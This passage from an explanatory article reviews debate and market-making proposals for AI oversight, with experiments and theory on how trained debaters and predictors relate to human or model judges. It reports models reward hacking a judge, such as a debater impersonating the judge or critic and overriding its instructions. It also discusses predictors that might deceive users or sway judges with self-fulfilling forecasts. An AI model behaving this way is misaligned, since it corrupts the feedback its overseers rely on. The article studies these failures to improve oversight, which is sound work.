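The pattern reversed in the mixed juries, although only the difference between the two kinds of seven-member jury was statistically clear. Discussion also raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-member juries from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues don't know whether this came from the different models or the different backgrounds, and they didn't test voting in mixed juries. People did better, and their most accurate verdicts came from votes weighted by confidence.

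These results are only indirect evidence about a trained adversary. The debaters argued for assigned statements and were not trained on the verdicts, so they could not learn the jury's weaknesses. Market making could use a jury by training M to predict the jury's joint answer. Adv would then look for arguments that change that answer, including arguments that rely on an error most jurors share.

### Answers that ignore the question

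The judge might also have good reasons to reward a response that doesn't answer the question. Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* (2021) that very skilled debaters would usually exploit this. Suppose someone asks what 2 + 2 is. Alice answers 4. Bob describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues that rewarding his answer would do more good.

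The judge knows that 4 is correct, but her verdict also trains the debaters, so it affects what they will tell her in future. If she cares about consequences, she may pick Bob to encourage more information like his. In another example, the question is when to have lunch. Alice answers that the building is on fire, and Bob suggests one o'clock. Nearly anyone would pick Alice, and Collman doubts that we would want a system based on the values of somebody who wouldn't.

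This doesn't require the judge to believe anything false. Collman argues that the most valuable thing a debater could say rarely depends on the question asked. He is more than 99% confident that this is a problem for optimal debaters facing human judges who care about consequences, but much less sure when it would start to matter in practice.

Hiding the debaters' answers from the world whenever a person judges them would not solve the problem, because her verdict would still affect training. Choosing a judge who strictly follows rules would not solve it either, since a good enough debater might talk her out of following them. Collman thinks limiting answers to yes or no would largely solve it in practice, but would make the system much less useful.

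A commenter objected that the judge can use Bob's information whichever answer she picks. They added that if rewarding answers that ignore the question is harmful overall, a rational judge should realise this and refuse. Collman replied that rewarding such an answer is sometimes right, which makes it hard to recognise when a debater has manipulated the judge into doing so. So when a system fails to answer a question, its developers can't tell whether something has gone wrong.

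The argument also applies to market making, because M is trained on the judge's final answer. The problem has little scope in the yes-or-no version, but the open-ended version strongly rewards Adv for causing it. Suppose M gives the answer "Leave the building" a probability of 0.001, and news of the fire raises it to 0.9. If the reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the other answers keep their relative probabilities, Adv's reward is 5.9, compared with 0.90 for the laboratory report in the earlier example. After many such conversations, M might predict urgent advice for any question.

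### Influence that leaves the verdict correct

Even when the judge answers the question correctly, a debater can still influence what else she comes to believe, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater can prove this using the evidence that best suggests somebody neglected its maintenance. Nobody has checked the claim of neglect, because it wasn't the subject of the debate.

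The proof is for a mathematical model called doubly-efficient debate, and there were no experiments with language models. In the model, Alice states a probability for each step of her argument, and Bob may object to any of them. Alice wants to reveal a hidden fact with two possible values, so she shifts all her probabilities slightly up for one value and slightly down for the other. If the shifts are small enough, Bob can't distinguish them from ordinary sampling error, and Alice's chance of winning changes by less than 1.4 percentage points. But over T steps, the information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of each shift, until the transcript reveals a substantial part of it.

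The published constants make this a slow process. With K = 1, which means the conclusion is not very sensitive to errors in single steps, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400. If we ignore a constant the theorem doesn't specify, Alice would need around six million steps before the result guarantees that much has leaked. Choosing which evidence about a bridge to present could have a larger effect in far fewer steps, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

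Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob also object when Alice's errors lean in the same direction over the last W steps. Bob can then catch shifts smaller by a factor of √W, so with a window of 10,000 steps he could catch shifts 100 times smaller than he could by checking a single step. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her probabilities by more than the new limit wins less than 1% of the time. The judge must do more work to check a longer window.

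In market making, the judge reads the arguments but the users don't, which limits this kind of influence after training. If the judge decided thousands of cases in which the evidence leaned the same way, her views on related questions might gradually change, and M would learn to predict the changed views.

### Questions of value and the order of arguments

For some questions, it makes little sense to ask whether the considered judgement is true. If the traveller has heard everything relevant about Bali and Alaska and prefers Bali, there may be no further fact about which holiday she ought to prefer. In that case, a model that correctly predicts her considered judgement and reports it has also answered honestly.

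This defence works best when the question is clear and reflection comes to an end. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, warn that a debater could get the judge to commit to a framing of the question that leads her to an answer against her own interests. The traveller might agree early that the choice is about value for money and never go back to considering what she enjoys. Reflection can also take a very long time. One commenter on Hubinger's post imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People have argued about it ever since without settling it, so an answer reached after a few hours of argument would mostly reflect the assumptions of 1690.

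The defence also assumes that there is only one considered judgement. Suppose the traveller starts at even odds between Bali and Alaska. A strong argument for Bali should multiply the odds in its favour by 9, and an equally strong argument for Alaska should divide them by 9. If she weighed both correctly, she would end with a probability of 0.5 for Bali, whichever argument she heard first.

But suppose she gives half weight to any argument against the side she currently favours, so that a factor of 9 counts as 3. If she hears the case for Bali first, her odds rise to 9 and then fall to 3, and she ends with a probability of 0.75 for Bali. If she hears the case for Alaska first, her odds fall to 1/9 and then rise to 1/3, and she ends at 0.25. Both answers are settled, because she has heard the same two arguments each time and no others remain that could change her mind.

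M can't predict both. If Adv starts with the Bali argument with probability s, M's best opening prediction is

0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.5s.

Adv then earns 0.5(1 − s) by starting with Bali and 0.5s by starting with Alaska. As in the single-coin example, the two are equal only at s = 1/2, where M predicts 0.5. A user would take that prediction to mean that the traveller is undecided, although she would end up with a definite preference whichever destination came first.

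Researchers who run debates already take precautions against order effects. Earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time. They also showed every debate in both orders. Discussion among model judges may make order effects worse. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that when models debated one another to reach a joint evaluation, their bias towards particular positions in the text grew sharply after the first round.

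In market making, Adv can't write all its arguments at once, because each one responds to M's latest prediction. The designer could shuffle the arguments before the judge reads them, but a rebuttal makes little sense before the claim it answers. The designer could instead have two judges read the two sides' arguments in opposite orders and train M to predict both answers. A user who saw predictions of 0.75 and 0.25 would know that the traveller's preference depends on which case she hears first, which a single prediction of 0.5 would hide.

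## What have experiments found?

Nobody appears to have trained Hubinger's predictor and adversary together on a person's final answers. Researchers have tested parts of the process separately. Some have trained algorithms to forecast slow human judgements, with no adversary. Others have let language models argue without training them to debate, and checked whether a judge's verdicts improved. A few have trained models against a judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the grades that mathematicians give to proofs.

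| Study | Who gave the final judgement | What the researchers trained | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Volunteers, after a few minutes | Forecasting algorithms | Whether quick answers help to predict slow ones |
| *From Competition to Coordination* | The market maker itself | Nothing | Whether arguments from a copy of a model improve its answers |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Weaker models | Nothing | Whether a critic helps a judge to mark answers |
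| Carro and colleagues | People, and separately models | Nothing | Whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | A weaker model | Both debaters | Whether a judge stays reliable while debaters learn to win |
| Shao and colleagues | Mathematicians, later replaced by models | A grader, a checker of grades and a prover | Whether predicted grades are good enough to train on |

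### Forecasting slow judgements

Evans and colleagues collected people's fast and slow answers to estimation problems and political claims. Their data set concerns the first step, predicting what a particular person will say after some thought. They recruited volunteers through social media because they struggled to find a payment scheme that made paid workers try hard without tempting them to look up the answers to the estimation problems.

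The volunteers tried to answer correctly, but the algorithms had to predict each volunteer's slow answer. The researchers held out some of the slow answers and measured the squared error of the predictions on them. They then repeated the test with about 3% of the slow answers left in the training data, to imitate a project that can collect only a few.

| Method | Estimates, all slow answers | Estimates, about 3% | Political statements, all slow answers | Political statements, about 3% |
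|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on other people's answers | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| State the truth with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Average answer to true or false statements | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Collaborative filtering predicts a customer's film ratings from those of similar customers. The methods in the last two rows require the true answer, so they are not usable, but they show how far a person's judgement can be from the truth. A forecaster that knew the truth and stated it with certainty would have done much worse than one that always answered 0.5, because many volunteers ended up unsure or wrong.

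Knowing the truth was still useful if the forecaster allowed for people's uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster knew whether each political statement was true, and predicted the average answer that people gave to true statements or to false ones. It would have done better than every real algorithm. Evans and colleagues concluded that a model with better language and reasoning skills could improve on the algorithms' forecasts. The language models they tried were hard to train on so little data without overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of the training examples instead of patterns that hold elsewhere.

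The regression used only other people's answers to the same question, not the question's wording or the identity of the person answering. This method would not work for Hubinger's predictor, which has to forecast answers to questions that nobody has considered yet.

Removing most of the slow answers raised the best error on the political statements only from 0.123 to 0.127. The slow answers didn't differ much from the fast ones, though, so this is weak evidence that a predictor can be trained with few slow answers.

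For a better test, Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that need more thought and answers that contain more information than a single probability. They also suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with quick answers. They had begun asking researchers how useful they found machine learning papers for their work, a question without an objectively right answer, but didn't get enough data. Their partner, Ought, hoped the project would also help with iterated amplification.

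*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a later attempt at a related problem, predicting professional fact-checkers' verdicts from crowd workers' ratings. The algorithms also had data on the workers' behaviour, including their online searches, and combining several kinds of information helped even when the algorithms had to choose among 30 verdicts. But the slow judgement here comes from an expert and the quick ones come from other people, so the study is better evidence about replacing expert judgements with crowd judgements than about predicting how one person will change her mind. Neither project had an adversary that argued with the human judges.

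### Market making without training

Researchers have done very little experimental work on market making. The AI Alignment Forum's page on the subject, *Market making (AI safety technique)*, is a stub that lists three posts. Holmes's notebook runs the loop without training, and he calls it a toy implementation that does not evaluate how well the proposal works.

*From Competition to Coordination*, by Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, reports benchmark results. A single language model plays both market maker and trader. The market maker reads a yes-or-no question, makes a claim, explains its reasoning and gives a probability. The trader then writes one sentence to move this probability as far as possible in either direction. The market maker answers again after each argument, up to ten times in all, but stops early if its last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other.

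This stopping rule is loose enough to count probabilities of 0.42, 0.51 and 0.60 as settled, even though they are rising steadily and the answer has just changed from no to yes.

The researchers compared the market maker's last answer with its first on five sets of questions with known answers. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers general knowledge, and Scruples and two parts of ETHICS cover moral judgements. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

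| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (7 models) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT (5 models) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

The gains behind these averages differed widely between models. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the GPT-4.1 models, gained between 2.5 and 7.9 points on each of the five sets, while the other four GPT models gained about 0.1 points on average. (The published average of −1.0 on the justice questions leaves nano out, and including it gives −0.3.) Most of the Llama family's gain on TruthfulQA came from its largest model, which improved by 17 points. Qwen 8B did best overall, with gains of 11 to 18 points on all five sets.

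Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because they are capable enough to follow an argument and still uncertain enough to learn from it. The pattern isn't consistent, since the largest Qwen model had the largest gain of its family on Scruples. The gains could also come simply from extra reasoning, because the market maker gives its last answer after several more rounds of reasoning than its first. It is hard to know how much the trader's arguments contributed without a comparison in which the model reconsiders its answer with no trader.

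The trader was also less adversarial than Hubinger's. The researchers instructed it not to make up information and assumed that both roles would act in good faith.

Gho and colleagues also claim that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but their results table contains no debate scores. They add that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations, so the comparison is weak evidence that market making is more accurate.

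More importantly, the experiment did not test Hubinger's central claim. There was no separate judge, so the market maker gave its own opinion instead of forecasting someone else's. The market maker also could not learn from earlier conversations which arguments to expect, because the researchers trained neither role. The results show that some models answer more accurately after exchanging arguments with a copy of themselves.

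### What a critic adds for a weaker judge

Experiments on debate are more common, but in many of the early ones the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, so they could help simply by quoting from it. Overseers may not be able to rely on debaters having this advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal therefore gave the judge everything the debaters had and tested whether arguments would help it check an answer.

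The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution, and a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model read the exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers trained none of the models.

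The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The table shows the change from consultancy to debate. It also shows how often, when its verdict was correct, the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising the participants' claims.

| Task | Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
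|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and had no measurable effect on the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, a figure the researchers consider more reliable.

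Macro-F1 can rise just because a judge accepts fewer solutions. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 90% of all solutions at random has a macro-F1 of 0.40, while one that accepts 50% at random has 0.50, although its verdicts are just as uninformative. The judges in the three successful pairs, however, did become better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, since they accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

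From only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate helps when the critic is better at recognising correct solutions than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the first three pairs, and both failed in the last two. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds mathematics and describes the condition as a minimum level of capability for the judge. Both descriptions fit the successful pairs, so we can't tell from the data whether the judge's own ability matters more than the critic's lead over it.

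In the successful pairs, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's. The judge was mostly adopting the critic's view after checking it. This is useful when the critic gives its honest opinion, as these untrained critics largely did. A critic that had learnt to win might not, and the judge would then have to work out when to disagree with it.

The rebuttals made little difference. In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases when it saw only the opening statements, so its answer had practically settled after one criticism. But nobody had trained these debaters to find an argument that would overturn the verdict, so a better adversary might have changed it again by continuing.

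### People before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements, showed them a debate, and then asked them to choose again, to measure how their answers changed. They recruited non-experts online and balanced the groups so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. Each person read one debate, again with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides.

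Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, where one model argued for an assigned answer and the participant could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the first change was statistically significant.

These percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, so debate raised the number of correct answers from 38 to 53. The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. With groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the nine-point gap between the two groups' final answers. Part of the improvement also reflects the fact that the debate group did worse than guessing before reading anything.

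Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. For example, one debate was about American policy on supersonic aircraft, and the question after it was about an accident involving such an aircraft. Accuracy was 58.4%, which was not reliably above chance either. The experiment was too small to show clearly whether debate changes people's beliefs beyond the claim debated.

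People who were more confident after a debate were more often correct. Carro and colleagues pooled everyone who had read a debate on the claim they were judging, including those who later discussed it in groups. Of these people's answers, 61.3% were correct. The 27.6% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time. If a predictor forecast the judge's confidence as well as the verdict, users could therefore better estimate how likely the verdict is to be correct.

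The model judges behaved differently. The next table shows their accuracy when the researchers didn't instruct them to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

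Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The models began with much better answers than the people did, so their answers had less room to improve and more room to get worse.

To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also gave the models true or false general beliefs, as in the jury experiments. This lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. These three may have been following the instruction to hold a belief, which no argument could remove. The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore too strong for some of the models.

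The variation between judges matters for the other experiments, which mostly use models in place of people. A predictor trained on Claude Sonnet 4's final answers would learn different reactions to arguments than one trained on GPT-5.2's, and both might differ from a person's. Carro and colleagues didn't train a predictor, but they recorded each participant's answer before and after the arguments, which is the kind of data needed to train one.

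### Training debaters against a judge

A debater trained on verdicts has to anticipate them, so training debaters comes closer to Hubinger's proposal than letting untrained models argue. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions from assigned sides, and reported that this made judges more accurate.

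*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a larger experiment on competition-style mathematics problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who proposes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. A fixed, smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight separate times. If six verdicts favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure what the models had learnt, not to set the rewards.

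The experiments compared debate with two other methods. In one, Alice trained against the judge with no critic. In the other, she earned reward for matching the correct answer, which shows roughly how well she could do with perfect feedback.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and perfect feedback, though the gain was only about 2 points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that afterwards, with the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

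With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Without correct answers to check against, developers can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

This result depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticisms. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default when trained with debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error, which is a real drawback if the aim is a judgement that takes every relevant argument into account.

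Training also overrode the players' instructions. Bob's usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely later, since conceding earned him less. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she initially obeyed, then learnt to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. This is only weak evidence about a model that has acquired a harmful goal during training, since a prompt is much easier to override than such a goal.

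The experiment provides some evidence on whether debaters settle into stable strategies. Kenton and colleagues had Alice play against earlier and later versions of Bob, and Bob against earlier and later versions of Alice. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%. After that, neither consistently beat the other's older versions, and they showed no clear sign of cycling. But Alice's accuracy levelled off below what she reached with correct answers, so the players may have stopped learning before they reached the best play.

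In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob during training according to the correct answers. He learnt to say accurately whether a solution was correct when that was his only task, but he improved very slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. This is a small-scale version of the stolen diamond problem, where the AI system recognises the theft but can't persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

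Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less favourable result when they also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learnt to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse. The debaters could already solve most of the problems at the start, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long the debaters could reason. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains their contrasting results, but they suggest that debate doesn't protect a judge in every setup.

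### Predicting grades for mathematical proofs

Shao and colleagues come closest to training a model on considered human judgements. They wanted to train a model to write proofs. A proof can be wrong even when its final answer is right, so they first needed a way to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions, generated proofs with a language model, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.

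They then trained a verifier to write an analysis of a proof and predict its grade. If the mathematician's grade is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which gives the verifier no incentive to report its uncertainty, so a user can't tell from one answer how confident it is. Averaging many sampled answers, as the researchers did when choosing between proofs, gives some indication.

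The verifier could also earn full reward for giving the right grade for the wrong reason, such as an invented error in a flawed proof. Shao and colleagues therefore asked mathematicians to score the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without making its grades less accurate. These figures may overstate the improvement, because they come from the meta-verifier, which the verifier had been trained to score well with.

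After each proof, the model that wrote it also analysed its own work and predicted the verifier's grade. The verifier's actual grade counted for 76% of the reward. The other 24% depended on how closely the two grades agreed and on the quality of the analysis. If the verifier gave a proof 0, the model earned 0.24 if it had predicted that grade and explained the flaw well, but nothing if it had claimed a perfect score. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find errors in them.

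Human grades were the target only at first. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and mathematicians took longer to grade them. Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to label new proofs as follows.

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, several meta-verifications assess whether the problem is real, and the majority decides.
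3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade pass this check, the proof receives that grade.
4. If no analysis finds a real problem, the proof receives full marks.
5. Any other proof goes to a mathematician or is discarded.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. The researchers checked its labels against expert judgements and report that the two agreed well.

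Step 4 works much like Hubinger's criterion for a settled prediction, since a proof passes when no search finds an objection that would lower its grade. It also shares that criterion's weakness, because extra searches don't help if the model can't recognise a certain kind of error. If each of 64 analyses had an independent 10% chance of finding an error, they would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time, but the analyses come from one model and can all miss the same error. The flawed proof then becomes a training example with full marks, and the verifier learns to accept others like it.

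Mathematicians returned at the end to grade the model's best proofs, a check that doesn't depend on the verifier. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. For each problem, the model generated many candidate proofs and revised them until one passed all 64 of its own checks or it ran out of attempts. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed every check, so its predicted grades were a good guide to what the mathematicians would accept.

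Mathematics is a favourable case for this approach. A mathematician with enough time can usually find an error in a competition proof, so her considered judgement is close to the truth, and the rubric leaves limited room for disagreement. Also, nobody argued with the mathematicians before they graded the proofs. The verifier learnt to predict an expert's careful reading, whereas Hubinger's predictor would have to forecast the answer of someone who can't check the question herself and depends on an adversary for information.

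## What would using the trained predictor as an oracle require?

In the proof-grading experiment, mathematicians marked the finished proofs, which showed whether the predicted grades were right. Someone who uses Hubinger's predictor as an oracle would usually have no such check. For example, a user might ask whether malpractice caused a patient's injury, and M might output 0.62. Adv is no longer used, nobody presents arguments, and no judge later gives an answer to compare with M's.

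The user gets only M's opening prediction, so in that one prediction M must account for every argument a capable adversary would have found about this patient, and for how the judge would react to all of them together.

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger suggests that such an oracle would be enough if advanced AI is mainly useful for helping people think and make decisions, for example as chief executives or AI researchers. Before relying on M for such decisions, people would need to know several things that a low training loss doesn't show.

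### Questions that take longer than any in training

Wei Dai asked how M would handle a question that takes far longer to settle than any in its training, and gave the example of asking someone in 1690 about liberal democracy. He pointed out that people are still unsure whether it is rational to vote, or what stops harmful ideas from spreading where speech is free.

Suppose every training conversation settles within 30 rounds. One model forecasts the judge's answer at round 50, and another forecasts her settled answer. These answers are the same in every training conversation, so both models have the same loss, and training on more conversations this short would not change that. Now suppose a user asks a question on which the judge would answer 0.8 for the first 5,000 rounds and 0.3 from then on. The first model replies 0.8 and the second replies 0.3.

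Hubinger replied that he couldn't say which model training would produce, because this depends on how neural networks generalise. He thought the best available method was to ask what the simplest model that fits the training data would do. If M's objective was to report the settled answer, he guessed that it would have no fixed cut-off and might instead average the judge's answers over many possible stopping points, with later ones exponentially less likely.

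This would hardly help with the long question. If the average stopping point is round 1,000, only 3% of the weight falls in the first 30 rounds, so the model would fit the training conversations well. But over 99% of the weight falls in the first 5,000 rounds, and the model would output 0.797.

He was more pessimistic about what training would produce in practice. If developers simply scaled up the methods of the time, he expected M to try to deceive its users or, if it didn't, to pursue "some weird proxies" instead of the judge's settled answer.

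Wei Dai was thinking of urgent decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to support a proposed system of government by AI, or how to respond to extortion by a hostile superintelligence. Hubinger hoped people could put off irreversible decisions while they were working things out, but conceded that this might not be realistic.

Developers could test part of this by training M only on conversations that settle within, say, 10 rounds, then asking it questions on which the judge changes her mind between rounds 50 and 100. If M's opening predictions match her earlier view, it has learnt the wrong target. If they match her later view, that is encouraging for questions that take ten times as many rounds as those in training, but it is little evidence of how M would do on a question that people have argued over for three centuries.

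### Learning what the judge will accept

Even on familiar questions, M has to learn the judge's standards from her answers. Most theoretical work on debate is about who would win if both debaters already knew how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how debaters learn this. In each round of its model, a question arrives, one debater proposes yes or no, both debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters make a mistake if the proposed answer is false, but they never see the true answer.

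Lechner and colleagues first consider debaters who cooperate to find the truth and don't randomise. They define the debate learning dimension, a number that depends on the range of judges the debaters think possible. They prove that, if the judge's verdicts are reliable, this number is the lowest limit such debaters can guarantee on how many mistakes they make.

Opponents can make the outcome much worse. In one example, the same question comes up in every round, and the first debater chooses an answer and one of two arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the truth, while the other leads her to adopt whatever answer the opponent gives. The debaters don't know which argument is which. If the first debater chooses at random, it has a one in four chance of starting with the false answer and the unreliable argument. If the opponent then agrees, the judge accepts the false answer. The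 first debater has no reason to change, so the mistake repeats forever.

An opponent that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to behave differently, because all its strategies have the same worst case, in which it faces the true answer and the reliable argument and loses every round. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose minimising regret, which excludes unavoidable losses. An opponent that always disagrees has no regret, and the average number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. But in another of their examples, even debaters who minimise regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

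None of this applies directly to market making, where Adv has no side to defend. The results about unreliable verdicts are more worrying for M, because it also learns only from a judge. When a learner normally sees the right answer after each guess, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k mistakes in the long run, whereas in debate k wrong verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to k times the debate learning dimension.

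For example, Lechner and colleagues describe a case in which cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue, if every verdict is right. If on average 1,000 of 3,000 verdicts are wrong, the debaters can make at least 1,500 mistakes on average, which is no better than guessing.

A limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't determine when they happen. Debaters guaranteed to make at most ten mistakes might make two during training and eight later. In this model, the debaters keep receiving verdicts, so they can keep learning. Once M is used on its own, its answers no longer receive verdicts, and it could repeat the same mistake on every similar question.

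### Answers that make themselves true

M's predictions might also be accurate only because people believe them. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely because somebody makes it. Hubinger uses the name "Predict-O-Matic", from Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), for the sort of predictor he wants to avoid. He notes that a model trained purely to predict isn't automatically myopic, because its output can affect whether its prediction comes true.

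Suppose the judge in the malpractice case would answer 0.62 on the evidence alone, but trusts M so much that she repeats any confident prediction it shows her. M's loss is lower when she ends up nearly certain, so M has an incentive to determine her answer by predicting 0.95 or, equally, 0.05.

Hubinger wants M to behave like a counterfactual oracle instead, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe how it works. Now and then, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Its reward is

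R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the outcome, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule written as a reward. I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when its answer has had no influence. It does best by reporting the value of F to expect if nobody reads the answer.

To illustrate this, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a company would earn x without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of o changes its profit to

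0.7x + 0.6o.

If x is 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, the company earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Scoring an oracle on its published forecasts would therefore favour 10.5, while the counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 6. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, because each company earned 30% more than forecast when the forecast was published. A counterfactual oracle avoids self-fulfilling answers, but its answers describe a world in which nobody has read them.

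*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the same design with a diagram of two worlds, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. It concludes that the oracle has no incentive to influence the first world, because its reward depends only on the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prove false because people acted on them. It also describes a variant in which people do read the answers, but the oracle plans using a model of the world in which nobody does.

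Market making comes close to this design because the judge normally reads the arguments without M's predictions. But Adv can quote the predictions, and must do so for M to answer questions too large for the judge. If training continues after M's release, judges may also have read M's answers elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn about a similar leak. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may forecast a world influenced by the second oracle's answer.

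To check for this problem, developers could give M pairs of identical cases, adding to only one case in each pair a statement that the judge will see M's prediction. If M's predictions are more extreme in the cases with that statement, M is probably choosing them to influence her.

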